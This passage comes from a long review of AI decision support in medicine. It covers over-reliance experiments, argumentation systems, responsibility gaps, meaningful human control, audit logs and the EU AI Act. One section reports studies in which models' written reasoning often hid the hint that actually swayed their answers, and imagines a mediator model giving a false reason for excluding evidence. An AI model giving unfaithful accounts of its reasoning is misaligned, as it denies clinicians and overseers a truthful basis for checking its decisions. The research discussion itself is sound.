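| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions (%) | Disagreed with right predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 74 | 18 |
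| The same evidence, without the prediction | 54 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, without the prediction | 53 | 24 |

Showing people evidence on all three prices greatly reduced over-reliance and slightly improved their judgements overall. But the model was wrong half the time, which makes any protection against its errors look valuable. Compared with the first group, people who saw evidence on every price rejected about 21 more of every 100 wrong predictions and about 7 more of every 100 right ones. At those rates, they would make fewer mistakes only if the model were wrong in at least 24 per cent of cases. With a more accurate model, the recommendation would produce more right answers, unless people treated the model's advice differently.

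Hiding the recommendation also does not help when the evidence favours the wrong answer. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people click buttons to see evidence for and against. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The score was the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. People who used the buttons scored 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation, but these differences could be due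 to chance.

Only 63 per cent of the people with the buttons opened all the evidence. The model also did worse than 44 per cent of the people without help, so no way of presenting its output could have added much. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those with the buttons mentioned 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among those without help. The people with the buttons may have left some of the thinking to the system, even though it never gave them an answer, or they may have had something else to write about.

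Tasks about income and house prices are poor substitutes for treatment decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 clinicians trained in trauma care listen to reports about 12 simulated patients and decide, under time pressure, whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Depending on the case, the clinicians had no support, a summary of the patient's information with abnormal values marked, or the same summary followed by a risk estimate and a recommendation. The recommendation was wrong in a quarter of the decisions.

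The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and the recommendation as with no support. The summary alone had no clear effect, but it was not clearly worse than the summary with a recommendation. The summary did not give the arguments for and against each treatment, so this was only a partial test of Miller's idea.

The benefit of the recommendation is less certain because it appeared only when the spoken report ended, after many clinicians had already given their final answer. Those early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in cases where a recommendation was due, compared with 55 per cent with the summary alone and 56 per cent with no support. The recommendation cannot have corrected these answers, because the clinicians had not yet seen it. They may have been more careful because they expected one, or the difference may be due to chance.

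### Judging before seeing advice

A simpler design asks people to record their own decision before they see the system's. Miller points out that this is still Bluster, who now "pauses before stating their opinion". Earlier research reviewed by Le and colleagues found that people who decide first follow fewer wrong recommendations. But radiologists who decided first also made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were.

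The trauma experiment shows both effects, because many clinicians had chosen an answer by the time the recommendation appeared.

| Situation when the recommendation appeared | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, recommendation wrong | 31 | 2 changed to the wrong answer |
| Clinician wrong, recommendation right | 66 | 15 changed to the right answer |
| No answer yet, recommendation wrong | 12 | 6 gave the wrong answer |

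The clinicians kept nearly all of their right answers, but they also kept 77 per cent of their wrong ones. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, yet they changed their minds far more often, whether the system was right or wrong. Since both groups answered first, something else must explain the difference. CORA's users had evidence to read, and they were not dealing with a bleeding patient, real or simulated.

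In a third study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases before seeing an AI's advice. After they saw it, the share of plans that fully followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent, mainly because the physicians added things they had left out. Deciding first did not stop them from using the advice. However, most of the researchers work at Google, and the study assessed Google's models. None of these three studies randomly assigned some clinicians to see the advice first, so they do not show how much the order matters.

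A Norwegian hospital used the strictest version of this rule. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice*, followed the development of a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. This protected the nine infants from wrong predictions, but it also meant they could not benefit from correct ones.

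The developers' explanations of how the model worked did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction was more useful, because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. This is encouraging for designs that start from the clinician's view, but a study of three clinicians and nine infants is too small to show whether the comparison would improve treatment.

In an argumentation system, the physician could enter her own arguments before seeing the agent's. Her objections would then stay in the argument graph even if she found the agent's case impressive. The record would also show which of her reasons she had before she saw the agent's.

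### Discussing the disagreement

In the designs described so far, the system's suggestion stays fixed once the physician has seen it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma and colleagues present an assistant that uses a language model and can revise its suggestion. The person first sets out her thoughts. The assistant then finds the points on which they differ and discusses them with her, and she can revise her view too.

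In the drug example, the physician and the assistant might agree that X works and that the patient's kidneys are healthy, and disagree only about the old reaction. They could then focus on that point. If the physician explains that the reaction was a rash from a new soap, the assistant can withdraw its objection. But if the record shows that the patient needed emergency treatment, the physician can decide against X.

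In a study they describe as exploratory, Ma and colleagues tried the assistant on graduate admissions. They conclude that it could improve accuracy and help people rely on AI more appropriately. Admissions decisions differ from treatment decisions in that a physician can often learn more about a disputed fact by ordering a test, whereas two people who disagree about an applicant's promise may have nothing further to check.

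Letting the assistant revise its position during a discussion also carries a risk. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken reasoning can make a model less likely to list the right diagnosis. An assistant that agrees too easily would leave the physician more confident in her mistake, because she would think the discussion had tested her reasoning.

Busy physicians may not want much discussion. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 about a case had an average of 1.8 exchanges with it. Those who sent more messages did not write better plans. The model was an ordinary chatbot that did not look for points of disagreement, so a better-designed assistant might make a longer conversation worthwhile.

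### An agent that argues the opposite case

An opposing-case agent builds the strongest case against whichever option the physician leans toward. If she leans toward X, for example, it raises the old reaction and argues for the alternative. In an argumentation framework, it would search for attacks on her chosen argument that she has not yet answered.

The agent looks for evidence against her early conclusion, as the best anaesthetists did with their own. It also helps counter one-sided suggestions, because it doesn't just repeat the reasons she already has.

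The weakness of this design is that the agent objects even when the doctor is right. If she is right in 80 per cent of cases, four out of five of its objections are to correct decisions. She may learn to ignore the objections, or she may give up a good treatment because the agent argued well against it. The agent would be more useful if it stated how strong its objection was and could report that it had found no serious one.

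An assigned opponent may also prompt less creative thinking than a sincere one, as research on human groups by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggests. An agent built on a different model from the main assistant might come closer to real disagreement. Wu and colleagues had AI systems review medical advice, and scores were about 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed a different model's work than when it reviewed its own. Because the reviewers were AI systems, this result does not show that physicians would benefit from the objections.

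Clinicians also differ in how they react to disagreement. In the trauma experiment, an emergency physician said that a recommendation that differed from their own thinking was useful even if wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such recommendations "discomfiting" and said they led to second-guessing.

### The costs of extra thinking

These designs add less time than one might expect. Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their groups, which all took about 18 minutes. In the income experiment, each estimate took 52 seconds with the evidence buttons and 41 seconds with only a recommendation. The trauma displays did not slow the clinicians down, though they worked under a time limit. Medical evidence takes longer to read than a list of a stranger's habits, so these designs could add more time in a clinic. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment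 in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw advice first.

Miller expected evaluative AI to take more mental effort, but Kornowicz found no difference in how demanding people said the task was. This may be because many of them skipped some of the evidence, which would also have made the design less useful.

The evidence on satisfaction is mixed. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. But in an experiment Miller also describes, people least liked the designs that made them think, although these designs reduced over-reliance. In another study, which Mastrianni and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists disliked having to justify some of their decisions because it added steps to their work. Designs like Prudence may appeal more to people who hear them described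 than to busy clinicians who have to use them.

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, suggests that the effort might still satisfy people in the long run. If a decision turns out badly, a person who cannot explain why she followed an opaque recommendation may regret the decision more than one who worked through the reasons herself. This is plausible, but Koon proposes design principles and does not test them.

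The most serious drawback is that people sometimes reject correct advice. This problem was small for the group in the house-price experiment that saw all the evidence, and large for the trauma clinicians who had already made up their minds. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with moderate or high stakes, when the person has time to explore the options. A hospital could use it for a difficult choice between cancer treatments and keep simple recommendations for routine prescriptions. Somebody would then have to decide which cases count as routine, and if the system did this, it would also determine when physicians weigh the options themselves.

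### What if the AI does better alone?

All of these designs assume that the person should make the final decision. The strongest challenge is that some AI systems now perform better alone than physicians who use them.

Wu and colleagues tested this with cases based on real questions from primary care physicians to specialists. 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Plans lost points for including a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

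Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. In the older trial with GPT-4, the model alone also outscored the physicians who could use it.

A simple calculation shows why better systems make this challenge harder to answer. The physician's last word improves accuracy only if she corrects more of the system's mistakes than she introduces by overturning its right answers. Suppose she replaces 5 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones:

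| Share of the system's answers that are wrong (%) | Share of these she must correct to break even (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 5 | 95 |
| 2 | Impossible |

If the system is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, the physician introduces more mistakes than the system made. But this comparison counts every mistake equally. A physician who catches one fatal overdose and orders several unnecessary but harmless blood tests may lower accuracy and still protect her patients.

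People who defend giving humans the final say can reply that test cases differ from clinical practice. Wu and colleagues used more realistic cases than most, but they added missing details, and everyone worked from text. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient, notice that she seems confused and see her again next week. The models could not do this in the test either, but only the physicians lost an advantage they would have in a clinic. The automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which may have lowered the scores of physicians who expected a colleague to fill in the obvious steps. This grading probably does not explain the whole gap, because the main conclusions held when the researchers left out whole categories of action, such as counselling.

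Better treatment plans may also do little for patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in primary care in which AI assistance improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. This result weakens the case for AI advice in general as much as the case for letting AI decide.

A second reply is that the tests do not score values. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to her immunotherapy but wanted to continue. The researchers' example of a stronger answer is to withhold the next dose and refer her to specialists. Their example of a weaker answer is to try the drug again cautiously, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives. The specialists who wrote the scoring rules may well be right about the danger, but they rated only medical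 harm, so the score could not reflect how much risk she would accept for a chance of living longer.

The test also left out cost. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a much higher projected cost. In another study they cite, physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. These findings support letting a person decide what a treatment is worth, and for many treatments that person should be the patient. They do not support letting a physician overrule a system with better information on a question of fact, such as whether an antibiotic works against a particular bacterium.

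The third reply concerns errors. Even the best AI system in Wu and colleagues' main comparison made potentially severe errors in 2.9 per cent of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6 per cent. A hospital that relied on one system would repeat that system's mistakes with every similar patient, whereas different physicians make different mistakes. Physicians and AI also seem to miss different things. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the physicians' plans alone or GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

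This is good evidence for giving physicians actual influence over the plan, but weaker evidence for giving them formal authority over the final choice. The combined plans came from a fixed rule that accepted every suggestion, so no physician judged them. A physician may also become less independent as she uses the system. If she gets her facts from the system she is supposed to check, she will tend to share its errors. A second AI system from another company could then check facts more independently than she could, though it could not speak for the patient.

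The accuracy studies support only the conclusion that physicians answering written cases reject too much good advice and that many systems would score higher on their own. They do not show that patients would do better if AI made the decisions, because no patient in these studies received the AI's plan without a physician's approval. The replies support keeping a person in charge of aims and acceptable risks and having someone or something independent check the facts, but they give much less support to a physician's right to overrule the system on every point.

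## Who is responsible for the decision, and what can the record prove?

The person who makes the final choice usually has to answer for the result. This is fair if she could see the reasons for and against and was free to act on them, but less clearly fair if a system chose which reasons she saw.

In a variation on the earlier transplant example, a surgeon has to decide at night whether to accept a heart from an infected donor. Her screen shows three arguments: the heart is viable (V), the recipient could catch the infection (I), and the antibiotic teicoplanin will prevent this (T). I attacks V and T attacks I, so V stands and the system recommends accepting the heart. A microbiologist at the donor's hospital had submitted a laboratory result showing that this strain resists teicoplanin (M). The mediator agent, which decides which arguments to admit, classed M as irrelevant and left it out.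 The surgeon accepts the heart, and the recipient dies of the infection.

If the mediator had admitted M, the recommendation would have changed. Nothing attacks M, so it would have defeated T. Argument I would then have been accepted, and V would have been rejected under both grounded and preferred semantics. The surgeon had formal authority, but the exclusion of M determined what the system advised her to do.

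### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from two conditions for holding a person responsible, that she knew the relevant facts and that she could freely choose between suitable alternatives based on them. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets these conditions. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she can control it and is responsible for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

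Learning machines do not fit this scheme, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict exactly what they will do. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. An expert could check every diagnosis, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the system. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer did the best anyone could.

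In a symbolic system, the facts and rules are explicit, so people can inspect and correct them. With a neural network, people can only try inputs and watch the outputs, and they cannot look up what the network has learned or what is missing from it.

In the transplant case, an investigator could examine a rule-based mediator and find, for example, that it had no argument scheme for antibiotic resistance. She could then ask who wrote the list of schemes and who approved it. If a neural network excluded M as irrelevant, she might never find out why. The developers could not have predicted that particular exclusion, and the surgeon did not know that M existed. Under Matthias's conditions, nobody seems to be responsible for the death, which is an example of the responsibility gap.

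That conclusion is premature, because the developers could foresee that the mediator would sometimes exclude something important, even if they could not foresee that it would exclude M. They could have shown the surgeon a list of what it left out. Matthias thinks statistics about a machine's performance do not settle who is responsible, because they do not guarantee what will happen in a particular case. But people often deserve blame for taking a known risk when they could easily have taken a precaution. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly warning buyers about its dangers.

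*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Society already copes with accidents that are nobody's fault, for instance by sharing the cost through insurance. Compensation would help the recipient's family, but they would probably also want an explanation. The surgeon can explain why she accepted the heart, but not why M was missing from her screen.

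### Meaningful human control

A second approach is to specify in advance what control people need. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep it but nobody had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may be able to influence only an unimportant part of the process, have too little information, or simply press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

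Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, including in new situations. A good record of past answers therefore does not establish tracking. For example, one program correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

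The transplant system should have changed its recommendation when the strain resisted the antibiotic, but it did not, so it failed to track a fact that mattered. A single failure does not show that the system was outside meaningful human control altogether, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. The hospital could have measured the system's reliability in advance by submitting decisive objections to past cases and counting how many the mediator let through.

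Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. It is not enough for two people to meet one requirement each. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could have happened in the transplant case if the developers had known that the mediator sometimes excluded good objections and relied on the surgeon to notice, while the surgeon accepted responsibility but believed that her screen showed every objection.

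Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the choice to drink and drive. For similar reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the systems on board will let her do what she should, and designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. A surgeon who could easily have found out what the mediator excludes, but never asked, therefore bears some responsibility. If the designers gave her no way to find out, they bear more of it.

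The theory leaves open which people should have control. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of policy-makers, and it can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad aim. If the hospital's managers had set the mediator to exclude more objections so that fewer organs were discarded, they might have had meaningful control over the system while the surgeon had very little. An investigator could then trace the decision to the managers, but a patient who hears that the system is "under human control" will probably assume that the human is the surgeon.

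### Blaming the nearest person

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the wrong person can get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure she had limited control over.

Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open, and backup pipes could not deliver water because someone had left them closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed either problem. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from the level in a tank. The tank stayed full, so they concluded that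 there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information in a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and had not shut down the reactor. Most press coverage focused on the operators.

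The surgeon is in a similar position, because her screen showed the antibiotic but not the evidence that it would fail. Her name is on the acceptance, so she is also the easiest person to find. However, the idea of a moral crumple zone does not excuse every clinician who follows a bad recommendation. How much responsibility she bears depends on what she could have known:

| What the surgeon could see | Her share of the responsibility |
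|---|---|
| No sign of M, after training which told her that every objection appears on the screen | Very small |
| A notice that the mediator had excluded one argument, and enough time to open it | Substantial |
| The same notice, but every night and nearly always about something trivial | Smaller, because the hospital had taught her to ignore it |
| The laboratory result itself, which she had read in the donor's file | Large |

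People may disagree about the exact shares. But her signature looks the same in all four cases, so an investigator cannot tell from it which one occurred.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

The surgeon agreed with the system, but most of the ethical debate is about what a clinician should do when she disagrees. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a 75-year-old patient who has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The doctor, Parker, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The guidelines do not settle which is better.

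Three responses are common in the literature:

- Dr Parker could defer to the system, because developers train such systems on large amounts of data or on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners, and PE-TER may have neither piece of information. She also has to answer for the treatment.
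- She could overrule the system, which keeps responsibility with a person. But the guidelines that give people this power rarely explain when they should use it, and a clinician who simply dislikes algorithms may reject good advice. Pozzi and colleagues mention a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after a person had overruled a computerised safety system. They know of few documented cases of this kind in medicine.
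- She could ask another physician, who can exchange reasons with her and share the responsibility. But this delays treatment, and the colleague might recommend a third option.

Pozzi and colleagues think all three responses rest on four mistaken assumptions: that disagreement always needs resolving, that whoever has more authority on the facts should resolve it, that agreement is unproblematic, and that the clinician and the system are opponents. They would rather find out where the disagreement comes from. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritise different risks. PE-TER's advice might lead her to choose a short course of the blood thinner, which neither had proposed at first.

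Pozzi and colleagues' criticism of overruling is partly unfair, because a right to overrule does not stop Dr Parker from taking a middle course. A middle course is also not always safer, or even possible. Half a dose of an antibiotic may fail to cure an infection and still cause side effects, and a surgeon must either accept a donor heart or decline it. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard protocol for all disagreements. This makes sense because disagreements vary so much, but a hospital still needs a rule for what happens when time runs out before a disagreement is settled.

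Argumentation systems should be good at finding the source of a disagreement. Different evidence would appear as an argument that one side lacks, different weights as different argument strengths, and different concerns as a different ranking of values. Dr Parker could add the patient's experience with blood thinners as an argument and see whether the recommendation changes.

The transplant case fits their objection about agreement even better. Pozzi and colleagues use "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues, for cases in which a clinician and an AI system agree and are both wrong, and the clinician becomes more confident in her mistake. The surgeon's agreement with the system was very weak evidence that the heart was safe, because she had judged it from the arguments that the mediator had selected. The microbiologist and the mediator had disagreed, but the surgeon never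 learned of it. Deferring, overruling and asking a colleague all depend on someone noticing a disagreement, so none of them would have saved the patient, but a rule that a second physician must review every objection the mediator rejects might have.

### When a disagreement is meaningful

Kempt and Nagel, who proposed the rule of asking a second physician, have also examined when a conflict with a machine counts as a disagreement. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) describes three patients with possible breast cancer. For the first, the physician writes down the wrong treatment history, which is a mistake. For the second, the system misreads the images, which is a malfunction. In both cases, people should follow the side that made no error. Only the third case is a disagreement, because the physician finds no cancer, the system detects an early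 stage, and neither has made an obvious error.

Kempt and colleagues call a disagreement meaningful if the physician can understand how the system reached its result and can see that result as an assessment of the evidence. She must also accept that the other side may be reasonable and that her own knowledge is limited. The matter must be open to debate, even if the two sides cannot settle it. Nobody can disagree with a parrot, for example, because it repeats sentences without understanding them.

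They worry most that the burden of proof shifts to the physician. The system becomes a "shadow expertise" that she has to defend herself against, although it can never take responsibility for being wrong. She may then avoid suggesting a rare disease, since a wrong guess looks worse if the system suggested something else, or she may wait for the system's diagnosis and agree with it without forming her own.

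Kempt and colleagues argue that the physician should keep the last word, including the "prerogative to be wrong", because only she can take responsibility. However, she should not reject a reasonable suggestion from the system without a reason, just as she should not dismiss a colleague's second opinion. They acknowledge that this places a burden of justification on her, but say the burden is ethical and comes from her responsibility for the patient, not from any superior knowledge in the system. Yet in their conclusion they say the proposal does not shift the burden of justification towards physicians. A physician who has to justify a rejection will hardly notice whether the burden is ethical or epistemic.

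They also suggest that a physician who used the system properly and agreed with it may be responsible for a wrong diagnosis without being fully to blame. She at least did more to get it right than a physician who never consulted the system. This is plausible for a single case, but as a general practice it would reward agreement:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The physician follows it | The patient benefits | The patient suffers harm, and the physician gets less blame |
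| The physician overrules it | The patient suffers harm, and the physician gets full blame | The patient benefits, but perhaps nobody notices |

A physician who mainly wanted to avoid blame would follow the system even when she suspected that it was wrong. One remedy is to ask her for a short reason both when she accepts the advice and when she rejects it. Pozzi and colleagues support this kind of equal treatment, since nobody knows in advance whether the physician or the system is right. Writing the reasons would take time, so a hospital might require them only for decisions as serious as a transplant.

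### What the exchange leaves behind

An argumentation system appears to satisfy the condition for meaningful disagreement, because it shows its reasons and can store them. Shaheen and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on communication between medical specialists, and six mention the need to record the discussion and its conclusion. People can refer back to such a record later, and after a death it also becomes evidence.

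A record of the transplant case might contain these entries:

| Entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10, donor's hospital submits I | Someone raised the risk of infection before the decision | Whether the surgeon read it |
| 02:14, recipient's team submits T | Who proposed teicoplanin, and when | Whether anyone tested the strain first |
| 02:16, mediator rejects M as irrelevant | The microbiologist warned about resistance in time | Why the mediator rejected the warning |
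| 02:31, surgeon accepts the heart | Someone using her account accepted it after the mediator had rejected M | Whether she weighed I against T or only read the recommendation |

If the system stores only the arguments that the mediator admits, the 02:16 entry will be missing. Each remaining entry will be true, but someone reading them could wrongly conclude that nobody objected to teicoplanin.

The record is also a poor guide to what people thought. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a dialogue shows only the knowledge and reasoning that participants choose to reveal, and some rules record silence as agreement. Written reasons are better evidence, but a physician can decide first and find the reasons afterwards. If a system keeps asking her for justification until its recommendation matches her choice, she may give whatever reasons make it stop.

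### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

A stated reason is faithful if it helped produce the output. Suppose the mediator is a language model, and it excluded M with the explanation "not relevant to the viability of the organ". The model generated that explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the true cause of the exclusion could be something else, such as the microbiologist's junior job title.

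In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

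Other results from the same year are more reassuring. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without hints, whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. They looked for contradictory answers that each came with plausible reasons. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but well below 1 per cent for several stronger models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models nearly always revealed their use of a clue if it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. A mediator's decision to exclude an argument may need little reasoning, so it could be closer to the simple hints than to METR's complicated clues.

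Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But the basic problem matters in medicine because a physician's opinion can work like a hint, as it did in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. If she mentions the diagnosis she suspects, the explanation might cite only the patient's symptoms, even though her remark swayed the answer.

Argumentation systems with a separate solver avoid this problem in the solving step, because anyone with the same graph and settings can repeat the calculation and confirm that M would have reversed the result. Repeating the calculation does not show why the language model wrote or excluded particular arguments. Hong and colleagues showed that the decisions of ArgMed-Agents fit the stated reasons, but this does not explain the model's choices either, because reasons can fit a decision without having caused it.

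An experiment can provide better evidence than the explanation. The auditor could submit M to the mediator 100 times under the microbiologist's title and 100 times under a senior surgeon's, changing nothing else. If the mediator excluded M 90 times under the first title and 20 times under the second, the title clearly affected its decisions, even if the explanation gave a different reason. The auditor needs to repeat the test because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

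### What an auditor would also need

The recorded exchange is therefore only part of the evidence. Whatever the law requires a hospital to keep, an auditor would also need the following to find out who actually determined a decision.

- **Suppressed arguments.** The system should store every argument that it rejected, merged with another or never displayed, along with the rule or model responsible. Clinicians could then review a sample. If they looked at 50 of 500 rejected arguments and found that 2 would have changed a recommendation, the best estimate for the whole set would be 20. With such a small sample, though, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 70.
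- **What appeared on the screen, and for how long.** A surgeon who accepted a recommendation four seconds after a page of arguments appeared cannot have read them all. The opposite inference is weaker, because she could have left the page open for ten minutes while she answered the telephone.
- **Override rates.** Suppose the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the surgeons overrule it in 2 per cent. Even if every one of their interventions was correct, they caught at most a fifth of its errors. A higher rate would not prove that they were good at catching errors, since they might have overruled correct advice. The auditor therefore also needs to know how the patients fared, though this is often impossible to learn for organs that the surgeons refused.
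- **Versions and settings.** These include the language model and its instructions, the guidelines, the semantics, the strengths of the arguments and any ranking of values. If the developers repaired the mediator after the patient's death, a new run might admit M and give the false impression that the surgeon had seen it.

Collecting all this has drawbacks. If a hospital judges surgeons by their override rates, surgeons may reject some good advice to look independent. If it tracks how long they spend on each page, they may leave pages open without reading them. Detailed logs also contain sensitive information about patients and staff.

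The choice of what to log can affect who gets the blame. Recording when the surgeon opened a page and when she clicked "accept" is easier than preserving an old version of a model or thousands of rejected arguments. A hospital that logged only those times would know exactly how long she had looked at the recommendation, but would have no record of the laboratory result she never saw.

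## What does the law require of the person who decides?

European and American law generally leave the choice of treatment to the clinician and patient. But most of the newer rules on AI bind the company that makes a system, the hospital that uses it or the insurer that pays for the treatment. The clinician's duties come mainly from older law on negligence and consent. Legislators wrote none of these rules with argumentation systems in mind, so applying them to an argument that a system suggests takes some interpretation.

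### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, usually a hospital in medicine, chooses those people. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the article's list of what the system must enable the overseers to do. The table applies the list to the case of the surgeon who accepted an infected heart after the mediator agent left out a laboratory result.

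| What the overseer must be able to do | In the transplant case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that the mediator excludes arguments, and have some way to spot a bad exclusion |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a convincing case for the heart may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that "viable" only means viable given the arguments that the mediator admitted |
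| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Decline the heart |
| Intervene or stop the system | Switch it off and call the donor's hospital |

The surgeon had the power to override the system by declining the heart, but she had no reason to, because she never saw the laboratory result. Article 14 also gives her power only over the system's output. A system that let her ignore its recommendation, but did not let her add or change arguments, would probably comply, so the Act does not require contestability.

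The first row would help her more. A provider that gave her no sign of the excluded arguments would struggle to show that she could notice when the system went wrong. But the provider only has to enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", and it could argue that a list of every rejected argument would overwhelm a surgeon working at night.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for support could be important, since a surgeon who has the authority to reject a recommendation but only two minutes to read it has little support. A hospital that suspects a risk to health must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

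Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the hospital to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If a patient sues years later, a mediator's log of rejected arguments may be gone, because national rules on keeping medical records may not cover it.

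The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must name the people who checked each result, and in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical systems, so a hospital could meet the six-month requirement and still lack most of what an auditor would need to find out who determined a decision.

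### Which date applies to medical devices?

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
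| AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

For AI in medical devices, the date is therefore 2 August 2028. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and these can also be medical devices. The Omnibus requires a system in both groups to follow the assessment procedure for devices, but does not specify which date applies. On a plain reading, the provider would have to meet the earlier date.

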